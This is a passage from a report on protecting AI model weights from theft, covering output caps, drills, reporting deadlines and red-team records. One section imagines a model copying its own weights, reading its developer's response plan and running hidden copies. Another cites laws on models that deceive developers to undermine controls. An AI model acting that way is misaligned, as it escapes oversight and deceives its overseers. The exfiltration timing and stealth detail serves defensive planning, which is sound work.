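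Sweeps look for equipment that could bypass the cap and send data out, such as a small computer with its own mobile connection. At SL5, inspectors also look for drill holes and swapped cables. A transmitter installed just after a sweep could send 100 GB before the next one at about 0.3 megabits a second if sweeps are monthly, or 1.3 if they are weekly. An ordinary mobile connection is faster than either. Sweeps at these intervals can end a long-running leak, but they may well miss a single quick theft. To prevent such a theft, a company has to keep devices out and block their signals. RAND's SL4 benchmark bans phones, laptops and USB sticks from the area around the weights.

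The company can build its register of copies from its approval records. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy, and the company monitors and records the copying. To reconcile the register, someone compares it with a list of the copies found by searching the company's storage and a list of the places where systems have used the decryption keys. This can reveal stray copies that nobody approved, as well as approved copies that the search can't find, which may be on a disconnected drive or outside the company's control.

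A stray copy on an ordinary server has no output cap, so the theft times above don't apply to it, which is a reason to run the automated parts of the comparison every day. A full reconciliation, including drives in safes and copies held by other organisations, could follow each authorised copy, move or deletion, and take place at least once a month. These intervals are inferences from the two-month theft time, since RAND gives none.

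### The Security Level 5 Task Force's draft standard

The Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into something companies can build. It belongs to a US non-profit organisation and brings together AI developers, data-centre operators, chip makers and government specialists. It wants US AI labs to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to do so, according to its document *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

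Version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with no connection to the outside world. This network contains "Weight Enclaves", smaller isolated networks for the systems that need direct access to the weights. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and interactive coding there is forbidden. Each enclave stays within a single facility, such as a building complex.

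Hardware enforces a cap on the data that can leave an enclave, so the cap holds even if nobody detects an attempt to take the weights out. To stay under it, a developer can discard a model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or send summaries instead of raw results. The draft says organisations should calibrate the cap to the size of the model and the attackers they expect, but it gives no figure and lists the specific thresholds among its open questions.

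The draft also sets no frequency for exit tests. It adopts a NIST control that requires organisations to "conduct exfiltration tests" at a frequency they define. Thiergart and colleagues specify many of the other values that NIST leaves open, but not this one. This may be because version 0.1 concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, while a company can choose a test date much later.

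Most of the intervals the draft sets concern staff. Organisations must review the sensitivity of each job every year and rescreen the people who look after the weights every 13 months. This is looser than RAND's SL3 benchmark, which calls for screening every six months, even though the draft is for a higher security level. However, the draft adds intensive monitoring between screenings. For equipment, developers assess a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, for instance to confirm that the chips reject unsigned code. They also inspect critical hardware before first use and "periodically thereafter".

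In this design, enclaves may not connect to each other directly, so transfers above the cap travel on encrypted drives. The cap doesn't cover data leaving on those drives, so testers should check whether someone could carry away an unregistered one. According to the draft, current AI chips can't prevent composition attacks. In these attacks, an intruder combines several permitted operations to get data out, so a team that tests each operation separately would miss them.

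The standard is a voluntary preliminary draft. Its acknowledgements list the head of information security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic, with a note that the people named do not necessarily endorse everything in the document.

### Where protection by size fails

The tenfold discount may be too small. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, and RAND notes that versions with 4 bits per weight still perform decently. It adds that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each answer. Together, these reductions would shrink 1 TB to about 63 GB, which 50 accounts could send in under six weeks. But RAND doubts that a very small share, such as 1 per cent, would be of any real use to a thief. Both judgements date from 2024, and a developer can test them on its own model by compressing it and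 measuring what it can still do.

Smaller models weaken the defence more directly. If a 100 GB model had dangerous capabilities, the same tenfold discount would leave 10 GB to steal, which 50 accounts could send out in six days. RAND accepts that limiting output may no longer be workable if much smaller models become dangerous. The SL5 draft likewise assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs people need, and calls for other controls where this is not true.

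The 5 per cent cap and the tests have to cover all the sites that serve a model together, because each site is another place from which weights can leave. If a developer serves the same 1 TB model from 20 sites and applies the cap to each separately, the sites together can send out 1 TB a year. A thief who took a different part of the model from each site would have 100 GB in 37 days.

Public services are the hardest case because they have to send out data. A reader of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an online essay that argues for capping uploads, objected that a popular model runs many sessions in parallel. Suppose a service sends out 1 TB of text a day. A cap that lets it operate would also let 100 GB leave in under three hours. In practice, a thief would have to hide in the normal traffic, because customers would complain if their answers stopped. Using 1 per cent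 of that traffic, the thief could send out 100 GB in ten days. The essay argues that a cap is still useful where it cannot prevent theft, because an attacker must control a substantial share of the outgoing bandwidth.

Compression can also help the defender. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text is much easier to compress than weights, so a company could compress answers before they leave and lower the cap to match. If the answers in the example shrank tenfold, a thief with 1 per cent of the traffic would need 100 days. The paper also suggests that the most capable models could send only a few bits at a time to a weaker model outside, which would write the full answer.

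RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm that work. A developer can partly settle the question by measuring how much data its researchers and services send out in a normal month. If a cap that allows that traffic would still make a theft take years, the cap is worth having. If the theft would take only a few days, the developer needs other defences for that environment.

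## Tabletop exercises and response drills for suspected weight theft

A limit on outgoing data only slows the theft of model weights, so someone still has to stop it. If the alarm goes to a mailbox that nobody reads at weekends, or the engineer who reads it has no authority to disconnect a service, the theft continues. Companies can rehearse their response by talking through an invented incident or by practising on working systems.

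### Discussions and drills

NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) describes two kinds of rehearsal besides the tabletop exercise. In a functional exercise, staff do their jobs in a simulated environment. In a test, the company checks whether a real system works under conditions close to daily operation, for instance by cutting its power or timing how long staff take to phone everyone on an emergency list.

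The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the US government's general programme for emergency exercises, the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP). FEMA's *HSEEP Information Sheet* (2020) explains that this programme also separates discussion-based exercises from operations-based ones. Below, "drill" means any rehearsal in which people operate working systems.

A drill can show that the person everyone expects to disconnect a cluster no longer has permission to do it. But a drill on the public service could cut off real customers, so a company might practise on a spare cluster and use a tabletop exercise for decisions too disruptive to carry out.

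### From design to improvement plan

Grance and colleagues divide a tabletop exercise into design, development, conduct and evaluation. Design usually takes longest. Planning starts at least a month ahead, or three months for a large exercise. The organisers choose a topic, objectives and participants, and appoint a facilitator to lead the discussion and a data collector to record it. Senior managers and technical staff make different decisions, so they should practise separately before they practise together. A session for managers lasts two to four hours, and one for technical staff lasts two to eight.

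The organisers then write the scenario and the criteria for judging the response. Grance and colleagues recommend a short scenario because participants spend their time dissecting a longer one. A functional exercise also needs a timed list of events and "injects", which are prepared messages that force a decision. For weight theft, one inject could be a call from a journalist who has heard about the leak.

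Immediately after the exercise, the facilitator asks the participants what went well, where they need training and which parts of the plan should change. The after-action report combines their answers with the data collector's notes and recommends changes. HSEEP pairs this report with an improvement plan, for which FEMA provides a template. Corrective actions should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. To meet that standard, "Improve contact with the cloud supplier" could become "By 30 April, the head of infrastructure gets a number for reaching the supplier's network team at night and checks that someone answers it."

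### An alert from the inference cluster

Suppose that at 02:00 a thief starts sending data at 100 megabits a second from a cluster that serves a 1 TB model to the public. At 02:20 an alert shows the unusual outbound data. As in the earlier examples, a compressed copy of 100 GB would be useful to the thief. Sending it at this speed would take 2 hours and 13 minutes.

| Time | Event | Data already sent |
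|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The transfer starts | 0 GB |
| 02:20 | The alert fires | 15 GB |
| 02:35 | The analyst on call opens it | 26 GB |
| 03:05 | The analyst concludes that theft is likely | 49 GB |
| 03:40 | A manager who can authorise a shutdown answers the phone | 75 GB |
| 03:50 | Engineers cut the connection | 83 GB |
| 04:13 | The transfer would have finished | 100 GB |

The times in this example are invented, but a company can measure real ones in a drill by sending random data from the cluster to a machine it controls. The most important result is the fraction of the full transfer time that passes before the cut-off, which here is 110 of 133 minutes. The thief may still be able to use part of the data that left before then.

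The result depends heavily on transfer speed. At one gigabit a second, the transfer would finish before the alert fired. If the thief hid the transfer in ordinary traffic and took ten days, the time before the alert would matter far more than the 90 minutes between alert and cut-off. A company should rehearse both a fast and a slow theft.

To confirm a loss, the analyst has to distinguish theft from a busy customer, a backup or a faulty meter. The thief has probably encrypted the data, so inspecting its content won't help. The analyst can instead check whether the outgoing messages match customers' requests, where they are going and which accounts have recently read the weights. In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator can reveal each log only when someone asks for it, which shows whether the team knows what to look for. A drill can compare the team's estimate of how much data was sent out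 with the true amount. The team should also search older logs, since a thief may have sent the first part of the weights slowly enough to avoid an alert.

Another 26 GB left during the 35 minutes the analyst waited for a manager to approve cutting off service. If the analyst had been allowed to order the cut-off, 56 GB would have left instead of 83. A company may reasonably hesitate to let one person on a night shift turn off its main product, but it could allow a smaller step, such as lowering the output cap. If the analyst had lowered the cap to a tenth of the thief's speed at 02:35, only about 32 GB would have left by 03:50, and a false alarm would have slowed customers' answers without stopping them.

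Managers can decide in advance how sure the analyst must be of a theft before the company shuts down the service. Suppose the weights are worth $78 million, the cost RAND cites for training GPT-4, and the loss is proportional to the number of gigabytes stolen. Each minute of a real theft then costs about $585,000. If the service earns $20 million a day, each minute of shutdown costs about $14,000. On these figures, the company should shut down the service while it investigates if the chance of theft is above 2.4 per cent. The threshold would be lower if the company also counted the harm a thief could do, and higher if it counted the harm to customers who depend on the service, such as hospitals. The drill measures the time from the shutdown order until traffic stops at the network boundary.

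Replacing the encryption keys can stop an intruder from decrypting more files, but it can't protect a copy that was stolen unencrypted. It also doesn't remove weights from the memory of running servers, so the team should cut off the intruder's access first. The team then has to find out whether the thief took encrypted files, the keys or both. A drill can measure how long it takes for all old passwords, keys and login sessions to stop working after someone orders their removal. It should also check that legitimate servers can restart with the new keys.

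To preserve evidence, the team should isolate affected machines, leave them running, and copy their memory and logs to a place the intruder can't reach. Turning off a server erases its memory, which may contain the intruder's program, and many clusters automatically replace faulty machines and delete the old ones. HSEEP's analysis methods include reconstructing events, and the company can use a drill to measure how completely its team does this. If the organisers carry out 20 recorded actions and investigators later find 14 of them in the logs, the reconstruction is missing 30 per cent of the actions.

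When a company suspects weight theft, it should first call those who can help stop it, such as the cloud supplier. It should then contact authorities and partners that hold copies of the weights, because they may face the same intruder. A public statement before the company cuts off the thief's access could warn the thief, but a long delay leaves others unprepared for misuse of the model. A tabletop exercise should end with a written statement that separates what the company knows from what it suspects. Drills should measure how long it takes for a named person at each contact to acknowledge the message, since an email to a general address may go unread until morning.

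This scenario optimistically assumes that there is an alert. In the three CISA red-team assessments described earlier, the defenders either noticed nothing for months or did not act promptly. Some drills should therefore begin with data leaving and no warning to the people on call.

### When the source is an insider, a supplier or the model

If the suspect is an insider, the ordinary response plan may warn them, because they may be on call or belong to the chat group where the team discusses the alert. The plan needs a small alternative team and a separate way to communicate. The facilitator can test this by revealing halfway through the exercise that the suspicious account belongs to someone who received the first alert. The company then has to revoke the person's accounts, login sessions and building access at nearly the same time. The time between the first and last revocation is worth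 measuring, because a suspect who loses email at 09:00 but keeps access to the cluster until 09:40 has 40 minutes to act.

When the weights are on a cloud supplier's machines, the supplier may hold the network logs and control the connection. The guide by Grance and colleagues covers exercises within a single organisation, so the developer has to extend it to include the supplier. Ideally, the supplier takes part; otherwise, a member of the exercise staff can play the supplier, but will probably answer faster than the real support line. A drill can measure how long the supplier takes to isolate a test machine and hand over its logs. In a harder version, the intruder has come through the supplier's administrators, and the developer must decide whether it can trust the people it is asking for help.

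If the model may have copied its own weights, the company should assume that it can read whatever its agents can read, including the response plan. An AI tool that sorts security alerts may run on the same model. The response team should suspend the model's agents, cancel their credentials and investigate with tools that don't depend on the model. The team must then look for copies running elsewhere, starting with the company's own spare machines and cloud accounts. In a drill, the organisers can start ten harmless agents in different places and count how many the team finds and stops, and how fast.

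### Reporting deadlines to rehearse

The shortest deadlines leave little time to decide which law applies. The table lists the deadlines in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (the EU Code) and in two state laws on the most capable AI models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Text | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including weight exfiltration | 5 days |
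| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Both state laws | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

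Under the EU Code, the period starts when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. In the example, the company could hardly claim that it became aware only when a full investigation ended. The Code also defines exfiltration to include unauthorised access to weights in secure storage, so the company would still have to report the incident even if it stopped the transfer at 83 GB.

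The first report goes to the European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. It covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and its involvement, the company's response and any action it recommends to authorities. Participants can draft this report from the exercise notes, marking whatever they don't yet know. Root cause analysis can wait for the final report.

The company must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days of resolution. If it files the report on day 5 and resolves the incident on day 100, it must submit updates by days 33, 61 and 89 and the final report by day 160. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the remaining risks. A theft can therefore be resolved even though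 nobody can recall the stolen weights. The exercise should establish who decides that an incident is resolved.

The state laws are much narrower on theft. Under SB 53, exfiltration counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. The amended RAISE Act, contained in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same condition. New York's original version was broader and, according to the National Law Review, covered theft or escape of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

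A theft that has injured no one may therefore require a report under the EU Code but not under either state law. That can change months later if someone uses the stolen model to hurt people, and an inject late in the exercise can test whether the company would notice. Reporting duties may also differ in the variant where the model is the source. Both state laws cover a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls, even if no one is injured, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

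The state deadlines also run from different events. California's 15 days start when the incident is discovered. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The exercise log should record when each period starts. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but exercises can use its deadlines before then. Contracts with customers and suppliers may set shorter deadlines.

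### How often standards call for exercises

Existing standards mostly set a yearly interval for response plans, as they do for penetration tests. Applying these intervals to weight theft is again an inference.

| Text | What the organisation must rehearse | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | The incident response plan, including all its required elements | 12 months |
| FedRAMP Rev5, moderate baseline | Incident response, through a functional exercise | 12 months |
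| FedRAMP Rev5, high baseline | Incident response, with a functional exercise at least yearly | 6 months |
| New York's financial rules | The incident response plan, with all staff and managers critical to the response | 12 months |

The high FedRAMP baseline is the strictest, but its testing interval may disappear when FedRAMP removes most of the values it set for NIST's controls. NIST has already removed its own interval. In 2006, according to Grance and colleagues, SP 800-53 required federal agencies to exercise or test their incident response at least yearly, but the current control leaves the frequency to the organisation.

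New York's rule is the most useful on participation. Suppose 12 people take turns on call and three join each yearly exercise. The company meets a 12-month interval, but it takes four years to include everyone, and some will have left by then. The number of months since each person last practised is a better measure than the number since the company last held an exercise.

Grance and colleagues recommend exercises periodically and after organisational changes or updates to the plan. A developer would have good reason to hold one after taking on a new cloud supplier or giving a new person authority to shut down the service. A short drill of the changed step may be enough, since calling the new supplier's night number takes minutes and a full exercise takes at least a month to plan.

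### What exercises on AI incidents have found

CISA has held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies, US agencies and international participants, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The exercises were meant to show how these groups could share information and work together, and to inform a playbook for such incidents. The first, in June 2024, simulated an incident in an AI-enabled system, which is a broader subject than weight theft.

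The exercise's clearest benefit was helping CISA and companies work out whom to contact at each other after an AI incident, which Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports. Finding the right contact during an incident could easily take longer than the 35 minutes in the example. A participant from the security company Palo Alto Networks said that the exercise also let the group discuss current threats and how AI might create new ones. But these reported benefits are the impressions of an organiser and a participant, and they don't show that anyone would respond faster to a real theft.

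The general argument for exercises is similar. Grance and colleagues call tabletop exercises cost-effective for checking a plan's content, which is plausible. Comparing one year's drill with the next won't show whether these exercises also make people faster under pressure, because staff and tools change in the meantime.

A large developer with eight on-call teams, for example, could run a fairer comparison by choosing four at random for a tabletop exercise and giving all eight the same unannounced drill a month later. If the exercise made no difference, the four teams that did it would have a 1 in 70 chance of being the four fastest. Those teams might share some of the lessons with the others, which would make a real benefit harder to detect.

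## Records of methods, results and corrective action

Tests and exercises protect model weights only if the company fixes the weaknesses they reveal, and the last fix may come months after the testers have left. Records show staff what the testers tried, which findings are still open and whether each fix worked. Outsiders who want to check a company's claims about its testing have little evidence besides these records.

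### The documents for one test

| Document | Who writes it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Company and testers | Goal, assumed attacker, starting access, methods and dates; systems and copies of weights in scope; exclusions, with reasons |
| Rules of engagement | Company and testers | Signed permission, forbidden actions, emergency contacts, handling of captured data |
| Activity log | Testers | Time, machine, account, command and result of every action, including failed ones |
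| Findings report | Testers, with the defenders' timeline | Routes that worked and failed, help received, weaknesses, severity, root causes |
| Corrective action plan | Company | Owner, interim measure, remedy and deadline for each finding |
| Retest evidence | Testers | Steps repeated, variations tried, results |
| Signed closure | Someone who did not make the repair | Evidence examined, remaining risk, date |
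| Summary for the board | Head of security | Whether testers reached the goal, what they did not test, late repairs, accepted risks |

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115, 2008) covers much of the first two documents in a single assessment plan. The plan should specify the scope, who may test, the logistics, how to handle sensitive data and what to do if something goes wrong. According to a NIST bulletin (2008), the guide also includes a template for rules of engagement. GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, a US government template for buying penetration tests, still listed the guide in May 2025.

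NIST refers testers to SP 800-53A, its guide to assessing the controls in SP 800-53, for help choosing what to check. Testers select the relevant controls and a procedure for checking each one, adapt the procedures to the system, remove duplicates and get the plan approved. For a control that limits access to weights, the procedure might be to try opening a dummy file from each type of account.

NIST recommends using test machines that automatically log the testers' commands, and giving each tester a separate administrator account that the company disables or deletes after the test. If testers shared an account, the company could not tell from the log which of them had opened a file.

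The European Union's technical standards for threat-led tests in finance, adopted in February 2025, describe the most complete set of documents. The scope document must list every critical function and give the reason for excluding any from the test, and the company's management body must approve the document. A developer could list every known copy of the weights in the same way, so that nobody can leave out a backup without giving a reason.

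The testers' report must include the attack routes that failed as well as those that worked. Without the failures, a reader can't tell a defence that held from one that nobody tested. The report must also list any "leg-ups" (help that the company gave the testers when they were stuck). The defenders then write their own report, which matches each step of the attack with what they detected and the log entries that prove it.

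The testers have four weeks after the active phase to report, and the defenders have ten. Once the authority confirms that both reports are complete, the company has eight weeks to submit its summary and remediation plan. The plan could therefore arrive more than four months after the active phase ends. A developer shouldn't wait that long to close an open route to its weights, so it has to start its corrective action plan as soon as the testers make their first serious finding.

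FedRAMP's older process used a Security Assessment Plan, a Security Assessment Report and a Plan of Action and Milestones, its name for a corrective action plan. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* drops the separate assessment plan and report when FedRAMP itself certifies a service, but agencies that run their own certification can still ask for them. Under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), assessors instead give the provider a summary of their process and findings to keep in its own record. Ignyte, a compliance software company, quotes FedRAMP's explanation that providers mostly used action plans to accept weaknesses for long periods. The old action plan is still a useful model because it contains fields that the new rules omit.

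### One finding from discovery to closure

In this invented example, a developer runs a red-team exercise in March 2026. The testers start with an ordinary engineer's account and try to read a dummy file that has the same permissions as the real weights. On the seventh working day, they find the key to a service account (an account that software uses to log in) in a shared settings file. An overnight model-evaluation program uses this account, which can open the dummy file.

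| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and title | W-14: evaluation account can read weights without needing to |
| Found | 10 March 2026, 14:20, by the outside red team |
| Affected systems | Evaluation service account; main weight store |
| Assumed attacker | An engineer with an ordinary account, acting alone |
| Route | Copy the key from the settings file, log in as the service, open the weights |
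| Evidence | Testers' log, weight store's log, contents of the dummy file |
| Detection | None |
| Original severity | Critical, because one insider could read a complete set of weights |
| Adjusted severity | High after the interim measure; approved by the head of security |
| Root cause | The program stopped loading weights on 1 September 2025, but nobody had the task of removing its permission |
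| Signs of earlier misuse | None since 10 December 2025; no logs from before that date |
| Interim measure | New key, stored elsewhere; account works only from the evaluation cluster; in place on 10 March at 18:00 |
| Permanent remedy | Remove the permission; make all service accounts' permissions expire after 90 days |
| Risk of not acting | An intruder in the evaluation cluster could still read the weights |
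| Risk of the repair | Overnight evaluations could fail, so engineers try it on one job first |
| Owner | Head of research infrastructure |
| Resources | 30 staff hours |
| Supplier's help needed | None |
| Deadline | 24 March 2026 |
| Changes to the plan | 20 March: also remove the account from a research group |
| Linked findings | W-15: key in a shared file; W-16: no alarm for unusual reads |
| First retest | 20 March: failed |
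| Second retest | 27 March: passed |
| Remaining risk | An administrator could grant the permission again |
| Closure | 30 March 2026, signed by an internal auditor |

The fields come from several sources. FedRAMP's guide to completing the action plan (2021) requires a responsible person, the resources needed and both severity ratings. For each finding, the European Union requires a root cause analysis and the risks of not acting, and its red-team plan identifies the simulated attacker. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) has 11 fields for each vulnerability, including when the provider reduced its potential impact and by how much, but none for an owner.

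FedRAMP's severity scale, which runs from N1 to N5, would be a poor fit for weaknesses that expose model weights to theft, because it measures the effect on government agencies that use a cloud service. Someone could copy the weights without disturbing those agencies, so the weakness could get the lowest rating. A developer needs its own scale, based on how much of the weights an attacker could obtain and how many other defences would remain.

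The shared key and the unnecessary permission are separate findings because they need different repairs. If the company had recorded only "exposed key", it could have replaced the key and closed the finding while the account kept its access. The missing alarm is also a separate finding because, without it, a theft through any account could go unnoticed.

The search for earlier misuse is incomplete. The permission had been unnecessary for 190 days when the testers found it, but the company kept the weight store's logs for only 90. It can't rule out a theft in the first 100 days, and the record should show that gap.

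The first retest failed because the engineers had removed only the account's individual permission, and the account also belonged to a research group whose members could read the weights. A check of the changed setting would have missed this. For the second retest, the testers tried the original route, the group permission and three other ways to open the file. They also confirmed that a trial permission expired on time. The record should include the refused attempts from the store's log, because a screenshot of the settings would not prove that the system enforced them.

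The second retest came three days after the deadline, so the finding is recorded as three days late, along with the reason. FedRAMP's 2021 guide forbids changes to the original detection date, the planned milestones and, with narrow exceptions, the completion date, so the owner should not move the deadline to 27 March to avoid reporting a delay. Providers enter changes to milestones in a separate column.

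The records also cover the clean-up after a test. The European Union requires testers to remove their back doors and other malware, securely delete the passwords and keys they captured, and tell the company which accounts they compromised. In the example, the company would check its systems against that list before paying the final invoice.

### Accepting a risk for a limited time

Some repairs have to wait. For example, a firmware flaw in the storage machines might let an intruder who already has administrator access turn off logging, but repairing it would require a restart that interrupts a training run due to end on 12 June.

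| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Accepted risk | An administrator or intruder could hide reads from the weight store |
| Reason | Restart would interrupt a training run; moving the data first would take five weeks |
| Temporary protection | Two people approve each administrator login; a separate machine records network traffic |
| Owner | Head of storage |
| Approved | 20 April 2026, by the head of security |
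| Expires | 19 June 2026 |
| Ends early if | Attackers begin to use the flaw, or the run stops |
| At expiry | Engineers repair the flaw, or the chief executive approves a new acceptance |

The owner and the approver should be different people, since the owner benefits from avoiding the work. Under FedRAMP's earlier process, officials at the customer agency approved requests for exceptions, according to the FedRAMP *Continuous Monitoring Playbook*. A developer usually has no such customer, so a senior person outside the owner's department has to approve exceptions instead.

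The reason for an exception must be specific enough to challenge. Coalfire's *Managing Your Vulnerabilities, FedRAMP Style* describes a provider that justified an exception by the cost and complexity of replacing a device. The provider did not identify the device or explain which functions would break, so the reviewer could not judge whether the exception was necessary.

FedRAMP's *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)*, which is now kept only for reference, keeps approved exceptions on the list of open risks and requires providers to reassess them periodically. It does not allow such exceptions for high-severity flaws. Under FedRAMP's new rules, a vulnerability counts as accepted if the provider won't fully mitigate or repair it within 192 days. The provider must explain why, but the eight required fields include neither an owner nor an expiry date. A developer that copied these fields would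 have to add both, or its accepted risks could last indefinitely.

Someone also has to review all the accepted risks together, because a manager who approves them one at a time may never see the combined risk. If a company accepts 20 independent risks, each with a 1 per cent chance of leading to a compromise in a year, the chance of at least one compromise that year is 18 per cent.

### Measures and the summary for the board

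For the March exercise, directors need to know that testers with an ordinary engineer's account could have read the weights by the seventh working day, that nobody noticed, and that one critical repair was three days late. They also need to know what the exercise left out, such as the backup site, and any decisions that need their approval. They won't read every finding, and most don't need the technical details. A few measures show them whether the company is improving.

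| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of components on the path to the weights that someone tested within the required interval | Ignores components missing from the inventory |
| Median repair time | Middle value of the days from discovery to a passed retest, including open findings | Hides a few very slow repairs |
| Overdue findings | Open findings past their original deadline | Falls when managers accept risks instead of repairing them |
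| Repeat findings | Share of findings with the same root cause as an earlier one | Looks low if staff describe causes too narrowly |
| Retest pass rate | Share of repairs that pass their first retest | Looks high if testers repeat only the original steps |

A company should calculate coverage separately for each kind of test, because an average would not show how much each kind covered. For example, a company could scan all 40 components on the path to its weights but have skilled testers attack only 10. Its coverage would be 100 per cent for scans and 25 per cent for penetration tests.

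Leaving out unfinished repairs can distort the median repair time. Suppose a company has repaired five of 11 findings, in 3, 4, 5, 8 and 12 days, and the other six have been open for more than 90 days. The median is five days for the finished repairs but more than 90 days for all 11 findings. The board should also see the age of the oldest open finding, since one unrepaired weakness can be enough for an attacker to steal the weights.

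A repeat finding can involve a different machine or account. If testers in September found another service account with permissions it no longer needed, that would count as a repeat of W-14. It would suggest that the 90-day expiry did not work, or that engineers were renewing permissions without checking them.

Trends in retest pass rates are hard to read when there are few repairs. If 16 of 20 repairs pass their first retest, the pass rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 per cent. A fall from 80 to 70 per cent in the next quarter could easily be chance. A director would learn more by asking why particular repairs failed than by following the rate.

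Managers may also change the severity ratings that set repair deadlines. If critical findings have a 14-day deadline and high ones have 30 days, an owner can keep a repair from being recorded as late by getting the finding downgraded from critical to high. Keeping both the original and revised ratings reveals these changes and lets the board ask what share of critical findings were later downgraded.

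### How long to keep records

The table compares two AI-specific periods with rules from the payment card and financial industries. Applying the latter to model weights is an inference.

| Text | Records | Shortest retention period |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Model architecture, integration into AI systems, model evaluations and safety mitigations | 10 years after the model reaches the market |
| EU Code | Information on serious incidents | 5 years from the incident or the document, whichever is later |
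| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Penetration test results and repairs | 12 months |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Audit logs | 12 months, with the latest 3 months immediately available |
| New York's financial rules | Evidence for the yearly compliance statement, including repair plans | 5 years |
| New York's financial rules | Audit trails for detecting and responding to attacks | 3 years |

The 10-year retention period in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (the EU Code) does not seem to cover records of security tests on model weights. It applies to a list of items that includes "safety mitigations", which the Code treats separately from the security measures that protect weights. A red-team report on the weight store would fit more naturally under another provision, which requires companies to keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk management. That provision sets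 no retention period, and companies may wait until the AI Office asks before gathering the information in one place.

The 12-month retention period in PCI DSS is too short to show whether failures recur. A company that tests every March could delete last year's report just before it receives the new one, and nobody could compare the two. The five-year retention period in New York's rules would cover about five yearly tests.

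Weights stay valuable for longer than many passwords or card numbers. A theft might be discovered only when someone offers the model for sale two years later, and investigators would then need logs from the time of the theft. The EU Code warns that relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident.

Access logs for the weight store need little space. If the store records a million events a day at 500 bytes each, a year of logs takes about 183 GB. Ten years of logs would fit in less than 2 TB, so the 90-day limit in the worked example would be hard to justify by cost. Recording all the traffic on a large cluster would take far more space, so a shorter retention period may be reasonable for those records.

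A retention period that runs from a model's release may start months after the developer begins using the model internally, and it never starts if the model is never released. For test records, a company could instead count from the day it deletes its last copy of the weights or makes them public.

Old test records are a security risk because a report from three years ago may describe a weakness that still exists. The company can reduce that risk by deleting working attack code once the retest has passed and storing the rest of the record offline. It should keep the description of the attack route, the root cause and the evidence of repair so that it can recognise the weakness if it recurs.

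### A full report helps attackers, and a summary proves little

A full red-team report lists the account names, machines and steps that lead to the weights. An intruder who stole it while repairs were under way could follow those steps to the weights. Even after the repairs, the report would show how the network is connected and which defences the testers could not get past. But an outsider given a report without those details has to trust the company's description of what happened.

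The company can start by restricting the full report to people who need it. Engineers repairing one finding usually need only that finding. The company should encrypt the report, store it outside the network that the testers broke into, and log who reads it. Under FedRAMP's 2021 guide, providers may disguise the names of affected machines and should mark sensitive passages, which also makes later redaction easier.

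Outsiders can have temporary access to the records. FedRAMP's *CSP Authorization Playbook* describes an earlier arrangement that let agency officials request 60 days of access to a provider's documents in a secure repository. Temporary access limits how many old copies accumulate, but it can't stop a reader from taking notes or photographing a screen.

A redacted version can still be informative without showing an attacker how to get in. The company can give the dates, the number of person-days, the testers' starting access, whether they reached the goal, the number of findings at each severity and how many passed a retest. FedRAMP similarly prohibits providers from irresponsibly disclosing details that would probably lead to exploitation, but requires them to give customers enough information to make informed decisions about risk. It may also demand the sensitive details as part of a review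 or investigation.

A letter of attestation confirms that a test took place and met certain requirements. For a threat-led test in EU finance, the attestation must include the dates, the functions in scope, the length of the active phase, whether the company used internal testers and which documents the authority examined. It need not mention whether the testers reached their goals, so banks with very different results could receive the same attestation.

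On-site inspection gives outsiders more evidence without creating another copy of the report. The inspector reads the full report at the company and asks to see the repairs for a random sample of findings. Suppose the company has closed 40 findings, eight of them wrongly. An inspector who checks 10 at random has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one of the eight. If only two were closed wrongly, the chance falls to 44 per cent, so the inspector should check every critical finding and sample the rest.

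The company could also edit the report before the inspector arrives. To guard against this, the testers can send the inspector a hash of the report on the day they sign it. The inspector can use the hash to detect any later change, and it doesn't reveal the contents. It can't show that the testers recorded everything they found, so the inspector should also speak to them without the company present.

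### Legal privilege as a reason to write less

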